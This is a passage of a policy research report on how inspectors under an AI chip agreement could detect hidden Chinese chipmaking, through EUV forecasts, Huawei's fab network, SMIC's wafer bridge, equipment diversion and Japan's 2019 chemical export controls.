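Reliable production is harder still. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that meaningful progress would require a light source that is powerful, reliable, and doesn't cause too much contamination. Tin debris settles on the collector, so operators must replace the collector regularly. Langdao's 100 hours is only about four days, whereas a fab needs its machines to run for months with limited interruptions.

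A fleet of EUV machines would also need a steady supply of mirrors and spare parts, and trained engineers at every fab. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* suggests that Chinese firms might eventually want more than 100 EUV machines a year, over twice the 48 that ASML sold in 2025. An industry of that size would be much harder to hide than one laboratory, but an agreement's inspectors might have to worry long before China had a fleet.

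### When China might produce EUV machines

Forecasts range from 2028 to the 2040s, partly because they concern different achievements.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Official target reported by Reuters |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Judgement reported by Reuters |
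| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 | Judgement cited by AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial 5 nm production | 2037–2039 | Comparison with ASML's early machines |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial 5 nm production | 2038–2044 | Comparison with the whole industry's history |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Not before about 2036 | Comparison with ASML in 2004 |

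AI Futures Project reaches its earlier range by matching the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

The later range is based on the 23 years between the formation of an American-led EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. The same gap would give 2038 if China's effort began with its 2015 industrial plan, or 2044 if serious work began only in 2021, when Huawei took a central role.

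Both calculations depend on ASML's history alone, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know that tin works better than xenon, which ASML tried first, and they can study foreign parts and hire people who have built the machines. AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up some of the research, but does not know by how much. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than the firms that worked with ASML, and one weak component could delay the whole machine.

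UBS has a similarly long forecast for EUV but is more optimistic about immersion DUV. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that the bank expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031. The AI Futures Project's method gave 2032 to 2038 for a somewhat more demanding milestone, the large-scale use of 7 nm-capable machines. If UBS is right about DUV, forecasts based on history may also be too pessimistic about EUV.

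In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn said that China could build a one-off demonstration system but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. This fits most forecasts. China could plausibly print its first EUV chips around 2030 and still lack a commercially useful fleet of EUV machines until the late 2030s. Negotiators should plan around the earlier date, since a few slow machines could supply a secret AI project well before EUV production became commercially useful.

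### What outsiders could see

There were several public clues before December 2025, but none clearly pointed to the laboratory in Shenzhen:

- **2019–2020:** China began its recruitment drive, and Huawei recruiters were approaching ASML employees by 2020.
- **2022:** ASML's annual report disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. No public evidence links this to the prototype.
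- **March 2025:** The Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Social-media accounts claimed that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen.
- **October 2025:** A Chinese auction site listed older ASML lithography equipment.

TrendForce's *China’s Homegrown EUV Machines Rumored for Q3 Trial Production* (2025) repeated the Dongguan claim, including a prediction that trial production would start within months. No primary source confirmed the claim. A month before the Reuters report, TrendForce (2025) still thought that reproducing ASML's EUV technology and supply network would take years of research.

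Outsiders had good reason to be sceptical. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that rumours of Chinese lithography breakthroughs had circulated for years and turned out to be wrong. But an accurate rumour may look much like the false ones, so dismissing them all risks missing a real breakthrough. The Dongguan story had the wrong timetable, and perhaps the wrong city, but it appeared within months of the completion of a real prototype nearby.

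The public learned about the machine most of a year after it was completed and about six years after the programme began. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner, but the delay was long enough that an agreement could not rely on journalists for timely warning. The decisive information came from people who knew about the project, while recruitment notices and auction listings mainly corroborated it. Interviewing former ASML and Zeiss employees and protecting whistleblowers would therefore help inspectors, although European privacy laws limit how far ASML can keep track of people who leave.

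Information about China's domestic DUV industry has also been slow to emerge. Aishengna, the new maker of immersion machines, was founded in August 2023, but Reuters did not identify it publicly until July 2026. The company had no website. Corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, another lithography firm, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Company registrations and job advertisements can help inspectors find a new toolmaker, but usually only after they have a reason to search for its name.

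### New suppliers outside China

Western companies may also weaken the link between ASML's records and the world's advanced fabs. *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reports that xLight, an American start-up chaired by former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, was seeking $350 million to develop a new EUV light source. It would use a particle accelerator to generate the light and pipe it to ASML's machines. *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, a presentation by xLight's Kelez, shows one central building supplying two fabs. ASML would still know about the machines that print the wafers, but inspectors could no longer estimate the number of machines by counting light sources.

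Another American company, Substrate, is trying to build its own lithography machines using X-rays. If it succeeds, inspectors will need its sales and service records as well as ASML's. They should also watch Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that makes EUV sources for inspecting masks. No production lithography machine uses those sources today, but a secret project might find them useful for research.

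Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are also working on an accelerator-based source. Tom's Hardware reports that it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference and that the work is still an academic project. An accelerator that size would be easier to spot than a laser and a tank of tin, but inspectors would have to find out whether it served a laboratory or a fab.

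## Huawei's network of chip plants, and how it was found

Several Chinese chip plants appear to work for Huawei under other companies' names. Many are in large new buildings in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. The buildings are visible from the road, so finding them was easier for outsiders than working out who controlled them and what they were for.

Huawei had a reason to keep its name off the plants. In 2019 the United States put it on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters cannot supply with American goods without a licence. A plant under another name might still be able to buy American machines. ZeroHedge's *Huawei To Dodge US Sanctions With ‘Secret’ Network Of Chip Factories* (2023), which quotes a Bloomberg investigation, says that suppliers must look into a customer if something seems suspicious, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's stated needs. Kevin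 Wolf, a lawyer, told Bloomberg that without such a warning sign, suppliers have no duty to check what the customer tells them.

### The order in which the evidence appeared

The earliest signs of the network were company records and construction. SwaySure, a memory-chip start-up in Shenzhen, was founded in March 2022, according to eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network*. Construction of three large plants in Shenzhen's Guanlan district began the same year. In early October, Bloomberg reported on another Shenzhen start-up, Pengxinwei IC Manufacturing (PXW), run by a former Huawei executive.

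About ten weeks later, on 16 December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, added PXW to its Entity List because PXW might pass goods to a company already on the list. In its notice, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), the bureau did not name that company, but it did name Huawei when explaining why it listed the memory maker YMTC.

In April 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, told its members in a presentation that Huawei had bought at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. Bloomberg reported on the presentation that August and put Huawei's state funding at around $30 billion, according to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023). The five plants belonged to PXW, SwaySure, Shenzhen Pensun Technology, Fujian Jinhua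 and Qingdao Si'En. The SIA said it had only highlighted news reports from months earlier, so its warning gathered scattered reports into one list but added little independent evidence.

Reporters then saw construction workers outside a nearly finished plant in Shenzhen in late August 2023. The workers' safety vests named their employers, including units of two Taiwanese companies, Topco Scientific and L&K Engineering (OODA Loop summarises the investigation). Mobile World Live's *Taiwan companies aiding Huawei chip build up* reports that a third Taiwanese firm had announced on its website that it would build chemical supply systems for Pensun and PXW. Such a contract is better evidence of a chip plant than the outside of a building, because few other factories need the same chemicals.

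Estimates of equipment purchases came more than a year later. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022 and 27% more than in 2023. That implies about $5.7 billion in 2023, or $13 billion over 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later report from the same firm, gives a total of "over $9B". The estimates are good evidence that the building programme was very large, but they are too rough to work out how many machines the network bought.

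On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added SwaySure, Si'En and Pengxinxu (an earlier name for Pensun). This time officials gave Huawei as the reason. The SIA had named the same companies 20 months earlier.

That same month, Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reported that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers who had worked at firms such as TSMC, Intel and Applied Materials, and had sent teams of them to its manufacturing partners. One team had been helping Si'En for about two years. Another had gone to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company, around 2022 to improve the packaging of Huawei's AI processors. SJ could now offer an alternative to TSMC's packaging, though with about a tenth of TSMC's peak capacity.

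The best-known satellite images came last, in May 2025, when the Financial Times compared pictures of Guanlan from 2022 and April 2025. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, the newspaper also relied on people familiar with the project and on visits near the sites. The pictures confirmed how fast the plants had grown, but the link to Huawei came from the newspaper's sources.

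### Who runs the plants

Ownership records show that a Shenzhen city investment company owns PXW, Pensun and SwaySure outright and that an arm of Qingdao's government oversees Si'En, as Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*. But workers and industry insiders say Huawei runs the plants. Huawei denies claims that it controls at least 11 fabs, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust*.

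The equipment maker SiCarrier shows how little a company register may reveal. *China's Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) found that the Chinese register lists the same Shenzhen investment company as SiCarrier's sole owner, while the American Entity List includes "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases. The register is probably accurate about who holds the shares, but it doesn't record who sends the engineers, chooses the products or buys the output.

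Share prospectuses can help trace part of this network. MaxOne, which makes parts for testing chips, disclosed that more than a third of its sales in each of three consecutive years went to one customer, "Company B", a well-known chip designer. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, suspects that Huawei is the unnamed customer in this and similar filings. An inspector with a right to see MaxOne's accounts could quickly check whether Company B is Huawei.

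Satellite images also leave it unclear who controls the plants, and the images of Guanlan fit two conflicting accounts. The Financial Times reported that Huawei runs one of the three plants there and that SiCarrier and SwaySure run the others (heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*). Tsai and Li cite sources who think the supposed Huawei plant is probably SwaySure's.

Ownership matters a great deal for export controls, which depend on the buyer's identity. It would matter less under an agreement like MIRI's treaty, because China would have to declare every plant that could make AI chips, whoever owned it. Inspectors could visit all three Guanlan plants without first proving that any belonged to Huawei.

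### What a fab looks like from outside

A large fab is hard to mistake for a warehouse because it needs a substation, cooling towers, gas tanks, a water treatment plant and equipment to clean its exhaust. The table gives approximate figures for a large fab and for the small hidden fab from the earlier example. They are based on rules of thumb of one to two square metres of cleanroom for each wafer of monthly capacity, and 1,100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 8,000 litres of water for each 7 nm-class wafer. Real plants vary widely.

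| | Large fab | Small hidden fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Cleanroom floor area | 40,000–80,000 m² | 2,000–4,000 m² |
| Average electricity use | 60 MW | 3 MW |
| Water use per day | 10.5 million litres | 0.5 million litres |

The small fab's cleanroom would fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Its electricity use would not stand out in a manufacturing city, and it could reduce its water intake by recycling. Small fabs are less efficient than large ones, so the true figures would be somewhat higher, but probably not high enough to attract attention.

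The chips would be much harder to hide once they were running. Each would draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so the 720,000 processors this fab could make in a year would draw around 1,000 MW, more than 300 times as much as the fab itself. Inspectors who relied on electricity records might well find the data centres first, and by then the fab could have been running for a year or more.

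Each kind of outside evidence has limits. Photographs show when a building goes up and roughly how large it is, but they may not distinguish a chip plant from a display factory, which also has a big cleanroom, gas tanks and cooling towers. Heat from the cooling towers suggests that the plant is running. Electricity and water records give a rough idea of how much it is making, if the local utility is honest and the plant has no generators or wells of its own. The backgrounds of contractors and new staff can help narrow down what the plant makes. For instance, SwaySure's former head, Yukio Sakamoto, had run the Japanese memory maker Elpida, which strongly suggested that SwaySure would make memory.

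The process node is much harder to establish. If a 28 nm wafer takes 600 kilowatt-hours, a fab drawing 60 MW could be making either 40,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or 73,000 at 28 nm. The equipment orders might look similar too. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* quotes SemiAnalysis' argument that most deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools for 7 nm chips can plausibly also serve a 28 nm line.

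Published accounts disagree about what the plants in Huawei's network make. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* described Pensun as a 28 nm and 40 nm plant and PXW as a maker of image sensors and radio chips. A year later, Patel and colleagues called PXW an advanced logic producer. Tsai and Li then reported claims that at least five of the network's fabs could go below 7 nm, including Si'En's and SwaySure's. That seems unlikely, because Nikkei Asia had found Si'En still testing 14 nm production about five months earlier, and SwaySure specialises in memory, which has its own system of node names. PXW may have changed its plans, or the 2023 description may have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without a sample chip or a look inside the plant.

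### SMIC's wafer bridge

Two adjacent SMIC fabs show why it can be hard to decide what counts as one factory. They are joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between their cleanrooms. Patel and colleagues report that one building is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic chips. The other can import many more tools because it is supposed to run only older processes. A wafer from the restricted building could cross the bridge, be etched by a tool that the restricted building could not have bought, and return for its next exposure.

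The bridge is good evidence that SMIC could share tools in this way, but it doesn't show how many wafers cross or why. Public accounts don't clearly agree on which buildings it joins. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*, summarising a letter from Representative John Moolenaar, seems to place it between SMIC's leading-edge SN1 fab and its much older Fab 1 in Shanghai. If so, the bridge would be of little use for sharing tools, because Fab 1 uses 200 mm wafers and advanced fabs use 300 mm wafers.

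In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) responded by telling exporters to treat it as a red flag if two buildings are connected so that production can run across both, though it still counted each building as a separate facility. If one building makes advanced chips, the rules treat both as a single facility unless the exporter can show that the building receiving the equipment does not make such chips.

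This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it depends on a physical connection between fabs. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin, an unlisted start-up that plans to make gallium nitride chips, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pensun's new fab is next door to an SMIC plant. Neither pair needs a bridge to work together. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25 each, so a fab processing 2,000 wafers a month would fill 80 carriers. If every wafer had to make ten round trips across the street for processing, a single van could move the roughly 26 carriers a day in each direction. The fab would lose time and probably some wafers, but the people running a secret project might accept that.

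An agreement would do better to define a facility as all the buildings that a wafer enters, from its arrival as a blank disc to the final test of its dies. Fabs already keep the necessary records, because their production software logs each batch of wafers at each machine. If a batch appeared in the logs of both PXW and Pengjin, inspectors would treat the two as one facility. Neighbouring plants could count as one facility until their operators opened these logs to inspectors. Some ordinary chipmakers would then face inspections only because of their location, and could fairly object.

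Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, urged the US government to suspend all of SMIC's export licences unless China allowed a thorough audit of the company's facilities and records (Tom's Hardware's *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China*).

Estimates of the network's size also depend on what counts as a fab. Tsai and Li count 11 fabs in total. However, they attribute nine to Si'En, PXW and Pensun, and cite a satellite analysis that found three more at SwaySure, which makes 12 before counting Fujian Jinhua. The network may have 20 sites if research centres are included, and some of those centres are large enough to make chips in small quantities. A government could declare 11, 12 or 20 facilities in good faith, so negotiators would have to agree on what to count before comparing lists.

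Patel and colleagues warn that a company can send a tool to a warehouse and later install it in any fab, including a restricted one. They recommend repeating inspections after installation and assuming that all fabs in China can share equipment. In December 2024, American officials listed two research bodies, one of them part of SMIC, for acquiring or trying to acquire American tools that might end up supporting production at listed fabs.

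### Ion implanters that reached SMIC through South Korea

Equipment can also reach a restricted buyer indirectly without anyone disguising the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how the American toolmaker supplied SMIC with ion implanters, which adjust how well silicon conducts electricity.

Applied Materials had built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. In September 2020 the bureau told the company that it needed a licence to send SMIC this kind of equipment, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. The company applied for licences. It feared losing the business to foreign competitors while it waited, so it rushed through a plan to split the work between two countries. When SMIC placed an order, staff in Gloucester partly built the modules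 and sent them to South Korea with nearly all the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested them, then shipped them to SMIC. The outer enclosure and the unit that loads the wafers came separately from Singapore, as before.

Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials sent SMIC modules for 54 implanters in this way, in shipments worth $118 million. Two attempted shipments brought the total to 56 violations and $126 million. The company's trade staff believed that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products, because they had applied a customs law test called "substantial transformation", which does not appear in the export rules. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million. The bureau described this as the legal maximum and said the staff responsible had left. The company told Freifeld and Ward that the Justice Department and the Securities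 and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations.

American export records would have shown parts going to South Korea, where Applied Materials had long refurbished implanters for other customers. South Korean records would have shown modules going to China, and Singapore's would have shown enclosures. Applied Materials' order book was more useful than any of these, because the company knew from the start which SMIC order each machine was for. An agreement should therefore require toolmakers to report every machine by serial number and final customer, including work done by their foreign subsidiaries and contractors.

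Toolmakers' order records are less reliable when buyers lie. CSIS reports that SMIC, Huawei and others used shell companies to deceive American exporters. In those cases, the toolmaker's records would not show the real buyer, and inspectors would have to find the machine and read its serial number. The Bureau of Industry and Security can't do this often, because it has a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

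SMIC's managers pressed Applied Materials to hurry the orders because a shortage of implanters was holding up the expansion of one of SMIC's Beijing subsidiaries. An inspector who saw that request in early 2021 would have known which fab was about to expand. The request would not have revealed the node, since SMIC makes chips from 350 nm to 7 nm and needs implanters for all of them. The penalty came in February 2026, almost five years after the first shipment.

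### When inspectors could have gone in

Action under an agreement could be taken on less proof than a penalty or an Entity List decision requires. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to ask a question, and a visit could follow if the answer was unsatisfactory. The table shows when each sign of Huawei's network began, when the public learned of it, and what it could have justified.

| Sign | Began | Public | Reasonable response |
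|---|---|---|---|
| New company (SwaySure) | March 2022 | By August 2023 | Ask what it plans to build |
| Construction at Guanlan | 2022 | By May 2025 | Ask China to declare the site, then visit before machines arrive |
| Huawei engineers at Si'En | Around late 2022 | December 2024 | Interview staff and inspect the production line |
| Large equipment orders | 2022–2023 | October 2024 | Check every delivery address |
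| Contracts for chemical systems | By 2023 | 2023 | Visit before production starts |

The earliest useful visit could have been prompted by construction. A fab usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so inspectors who checked satellite images every month could have asked about Guanlan in 2022, well before it was likely to produce chips. China builds many factories, and most would have an innocent explanation. Inspectors could ask about all of them with little effort and visit only the sites whose owners gave poor explanations.

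Equipment orders would be the strongest grounds for an inspection. McGuire (2025) told Congress that equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, so a company that has spent billions of dollars on etching and deposition tools is almost certainly building one. Toolmakers usually receive orders months before they deliver, so inspectors with access to order books under an agreement could have been alerted in 2022 or 2023, while the buildings were still going up. Each toolmaker saw only its own sales, and outsiders did not publish an estimate of the total until October 2024.

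Inspectors would have had less warning about the plants that Huawei reportedly bought. If a company took over an existing fab, satellite images would show no new construction, and the fab's electricity and water use might barely change. Si'En was already a chipmaker when Huawei's engineers arrived, and it moved on to testing 14 nm chips. Inspectors would be most likely to notice such a change early from new equipment orders and from engineers who knew why they had been sent there. A government that wanted to break an agreement would therefore have good reason to convert an old fab instead of building a new one.

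## Japan's 2019 controls on chip materials, and what supplies can reveal

A fab buys most of its machines once but has to keep buying chemicals, so its suppliers could help inspectors find it and estimate how much it makes. Japan came close to setting up a system that could do this in July 2019, when its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that exporters would need individual licences to send South Korea photoresist (the light-sensitive coating for wafers), hydrogen fluoride or fluorinated polyimide. Until then they had used bulk licences, which cover many shipments.

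Hydrogen fluoride is used to etch and clean silicon, and also to make the nerve agent sarin, as Takayama explains in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*. Fluorinated polyimide is used in phone displays, so tracking it does little to help find chip factories.

METI said that trust between the countries had broken down and that "inappropriate" cases had occurred, which it did not describe. According to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), news media mostly saw the licences as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. South Korea's government treated them as an attack on its chip industry, and Korean firms began looking for other suppliers.

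Japan's share of the trade depends on what analysts count. *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* (2019), by the Japanese export-control institute CISTEC, cites Korean trade figures for early 2019. In those figures, Japan supplied 91.9% of South Korea's photoresist imports, 43.9% of its hydrogen fluoride imports and 93.7% of its polyimide imports. Makioka and Zhang's figures for 2018 are 88%, 32% and 21%, respectively. The polyimide figures probably differ so much because they cover different customs categories. For the high-purity hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers need, M&A Online (2019) puts Japan's share above 90%.

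### What the licences asked for

*Japan's Security Export Licensing Practice* (METI, 2020) describes the information officials can demand. The end user may have to sign a certificate stating exactly where it will use the goods, their purpose, the quantity and the contract number. In the certificate, the end user also promises not to re-export the goods without consent. Exporters may have to visit the site, photograph the company's nameplate and equipment, and report any other companies in the same building. Some licences require further reports after delivery.

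Officials also check whether the quantity makes sense. In one of METI's examples, a company buys 100 kg of a chemical each year and makes 50 kg of product from it. Its purchases then double while its output stays the same, and it applies for 300 kg. Officials would want to know where the extra chemical had gone. Inspectors could ask the same question of a fab whose resist purchases rose faster than its wafer output.

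METI may not have used all of these general procedures in South Korea. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) describes the purpose as "traceability", meaning that the authorities would know where the goods ended up. Each licence covered a contract and normally lasted six months. METI took 30–40 days to approve the first EUV resist licences and 50–90 days for hydrogen fluoride gas.

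Approval for liquid hydrogen fluoride took longer. According to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*, METI asked for documents that it normally required for countries under a United Nations arms embargo. It approved Stella Chemifa's first exports in November 2019, and later those of Morita Chemical, the other main producer.

### How Korean firms found other suppliers

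Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. They compared these exports with Japan's exports of similar products and its exports to other countries, which helps separate the effect of the controls from wider changes in demand. M&A Online reports that Korean customs recorded no hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan in August.

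South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride changed little, because firms bought more from Taiwan and the United States. By early September, Soulbrain and ENF Technology were purifying Chinese hydrogen fluoride to 99.999% and supplying it to Samsung. In October, South Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production, according to CISTEC.

Many of these changes lasted. Jeong reports in *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again* that imports of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan recovered to only $11.1 million in 2021. Makioka and Zhang's figure for 2018 is $73 million, although it may cover more grades. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that Korean firms able to make the controlled materials expanded their factories but did not increase research spending, which suggests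 that they already had much of the necessary knowledge.

Photoresist imports from Japan barely fell, because the controls covered only EUV resist, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. Japan also kept approving sales. SamMobile's *Samsung secures 6 months' worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions* (2019) reports that Samsung obtained a three-month supply in early August and another six months' worth later that month.

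Samsung also began buying EUV resist from a Belgian joint venture between JSR, a Japanese resist maker, and the research centre imec. The value of South Korea's resist imports from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5% in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the rise came from a higher average price, which suggests that EUV resist, at $3,500–4,400 a kilogram, was replacing much cheaper products. Applied to the 2018 import value of $3.9 million, the rise would be worth about $37 million a year, enough to buy roughly nine tonnes of EUV resist.

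Japanese export records would have missed the Belgian sales, so chemical suppliers, like toolmakers, should have to report for their foreign plants and joint ventures too. An agreement would also have to reassure buyers that honest reporting would not cut off their supplies. Otherwise they would have the same reason as Korean firms to find suppliers that did not report.

Japan restored three-year bulk licences for some photoresist in December 2019, according to *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019). All three materials returned to bulk licensing in March 2023, under METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023).

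### What the trade figures revealed

During the dispute, trade data correctly pointed to the regions of China where Korean companies had chip factories. Japan sent South Korea about 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride in 2018, and CISTEC cites figures showing that about 4,000 tonnes then went on to China. About 70% of that went to Shaanxi province and 30% to Jiangsu, both of which had Korean chip factories. Those factories were already publicly known, so this was an easy test, but if they had been secret, the same data might have given inspectors a region to search.

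Japanese exporters had sent the chemical to South Korea under bulk licences for use there. South Korea had approved the re-exports, but CISTEC argues that they also needed Japanese permission. Itsunori Onodera, a politician in Japan's ruling party, complained that South Korea could account for only 70 of every 100 units it received. If he meant the numbers literally, the shipments to China, which were about 11% of the total, would explain roughly a third of the missing 30 units.

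Another gap was harder to explain. South Korea recorded exports of 39,650 kg of hydrogen fluoride to Japan, but Japan recorded imports of only 120 kg. The Korean government said that firms had returned a defective batch. Japanese customs may have recorded the returns under another heading, or someone may have diverted the chemical. The missing amount was about 0.1% of South Korea's annual hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan, so an inspector who looked only at large flows would have overlooked it.

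Customs data can also suggest links that may not exist. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment fell by 98.6% in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that firms may have delayed buying machines because they lacked the chemicals to run them. A slump in memory demand seems at least as likely an explanation, since Japan approved export licences for EUV resist within weeks. A few expensive machines can also change a quarterly total sharply.

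### Which supplies point to an advanced fab

A supply is most useful to inspectors if only advanced fabs need it, few companies make it, and buyers have to reorder it often. Hydrogen fluoride doesn't meet the first condition because both old and new fabs use it. EUV photoresist meets these conditions better. TrendForce cites estimates that Japanese companies hold more than 70% of the photoresist market and 95% of the EUV resist market.

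Fabs cannot easily change photoresist suppliers. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading Japanese maker, told Taipei Times (2019) that developing a new resist takes up to two years. TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK Hynix need about a year of new tests even when a supplier changes the ingredients of an existing resist. A secret fab might skip some tests, but poor resist can ruin wafers. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* mentions a bad batch that reached TSMC in 2019.

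Photoresist also expires within months, which limits stockpiling, although chipmakers usually hold several months' supply. A fab that received its last delivery in January could still be printing wafers in summer, so a break in orders would not prove that it had closed.

EUV resist, like an EUV machine, could be used to make memory chips instead of AI processors, as UBS's *APAC Chemicals* makes clear. Resist deliveries to an address with no declared EUV machine would still be very suspicious.

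Sean (2026), in *Photoresist vs Photomask*, points out that a fab uses up resist on every wafer but can reuse a mask. Orders for mask blanks, the coated plates from which mask shops make masks, therefore show that someone is preparing a new design or replacing old masks, but reveal little about how many chips the fab will print. A chip with 14 EUV layers needs at least 14 EUV masks. A secret fab that made one design for years could buy all its blanks, including spares, in a few boxes before an agreement began.

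A pellicle is a thin membrane that keeps dust off a mask. EUV pellicles wear out under the light, so replacement orders give some idea of output. But a fab can print without them if it inspects its masks more often and accepts more defects.

Mask-making machines are worth tracking because they are few, expensive and long-lasting. Electron-beam writers draw the pattern on each mask, and JEOL and NuFlare of Japan together had 91% of the market for electron-beam tools around 2021, according to Lin. Lasertec, also Japanese, makes the machines that inspect finished masks with EUV light. One mask shop can serve several fabs, so finding a secret shop could lead inspectors to more than one fab. But a cheat could do without its own shop by ordering masks from a legitimate one under a false description.

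| Supply | Main makers | Specific to advanced chips | How long it keeps | Ease of replacing or stockpiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Yes, including memory | Months | Hard to replace or stockpile |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | Yes, including memory | Years | Hard to replace, easy to stockpile |
| EUV pellicles | Mitsui Chemicals | Yes, including memory | Years until use | Fabs can work without them |
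| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly AI chips | Years | Hard to replace, easy to stockpile |
| Packaging substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Shinko | No, many large processors need them | Around a year or more | Several suppliers, fairly easy to stockpile |
| Electron-beam mask writers | NuFlare, JEOL, IMS | Partly, since they also write ordinary masks | Many years with servicing | Hard to replace, but one can serve several fabs |
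| EUV mask inspection machines | Lasertec | Yes, including memory | Many years with servicing | Slower methods exist |

Packaging substrates, the boards that connect a chip package to the server, are less useful because ordinary server processors need them too. AI packages are unusually large, so an order for very large substrates might be worth asking about.

### Estimating wafers from resist deliveries

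If inspectors knew how much EUV resist a fab had received, they could estimate its output:

wafers = resist delivered × share used on product wafers ÷ (EUV layers per wafer × resist per layer)

The "share used" allows for resist that the fab uses on test wafers, flushes through pipes or throws away when it expires. The machine spins the wafer to spread the resist, and most of the liquid flies off the edge, so the amount used per layer depends on the equipment and how carefully engineers set it up. The table assumes a delivery of 1,000 kg, or about 1,000 litres, worth around $4 million. The resist volumes and shares used are illustrative, but the layer counts come from the earlier estimate for one EUV machine.

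| | Low output | Middle | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share used on product wafers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| EUV layers per wafer | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Resist per layer | 2 ml | 1 ml | 0.5 ml |
| Finished wafers | 12,000 | 57,000 | 180,000 |
| H100-sized processors, at 30 working dies per wafer | 360,000 | 1.7 million | 5.4 million |

The highest estimate is 15 times the lowest. Much of this gap comes from uncertainty about how much resist each layer uses. Even if inspectors knew that the fab used 14 EUV layers and wasted 20% of its resist, the estimate would range from 29,000 wafers at 2 ml per layer to 114,000 at 0.5 ml.

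Inspectors could get much better results at a declared fab by measuring its resist use per wafer and watching for changes. They would have to measure again when the process changed. Digital Today reports that 2 nm processes use over 30% more EUV layers than 3 nm ones, so a fab could need much more resist without making more wafers. A fab might also switch to Lam Research's dry resist process, which SemiAnalysis describes as a rival to liquid resist. Its purchases of liquid resist would then fall while its output stayed the same.

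The small hidden fab from the earlier examples, which processes 2,000 wafers a month, would need about 420 kg of EUV resist a year under the middle assumptions, or about two four-litre bottles a week. South Korea imported roughly 2.6 million kg of resist from Japan in 2018, so such a small amount would never show up in national trade figures. Inspectors would need the supplier's list of customers and delivery addresses.

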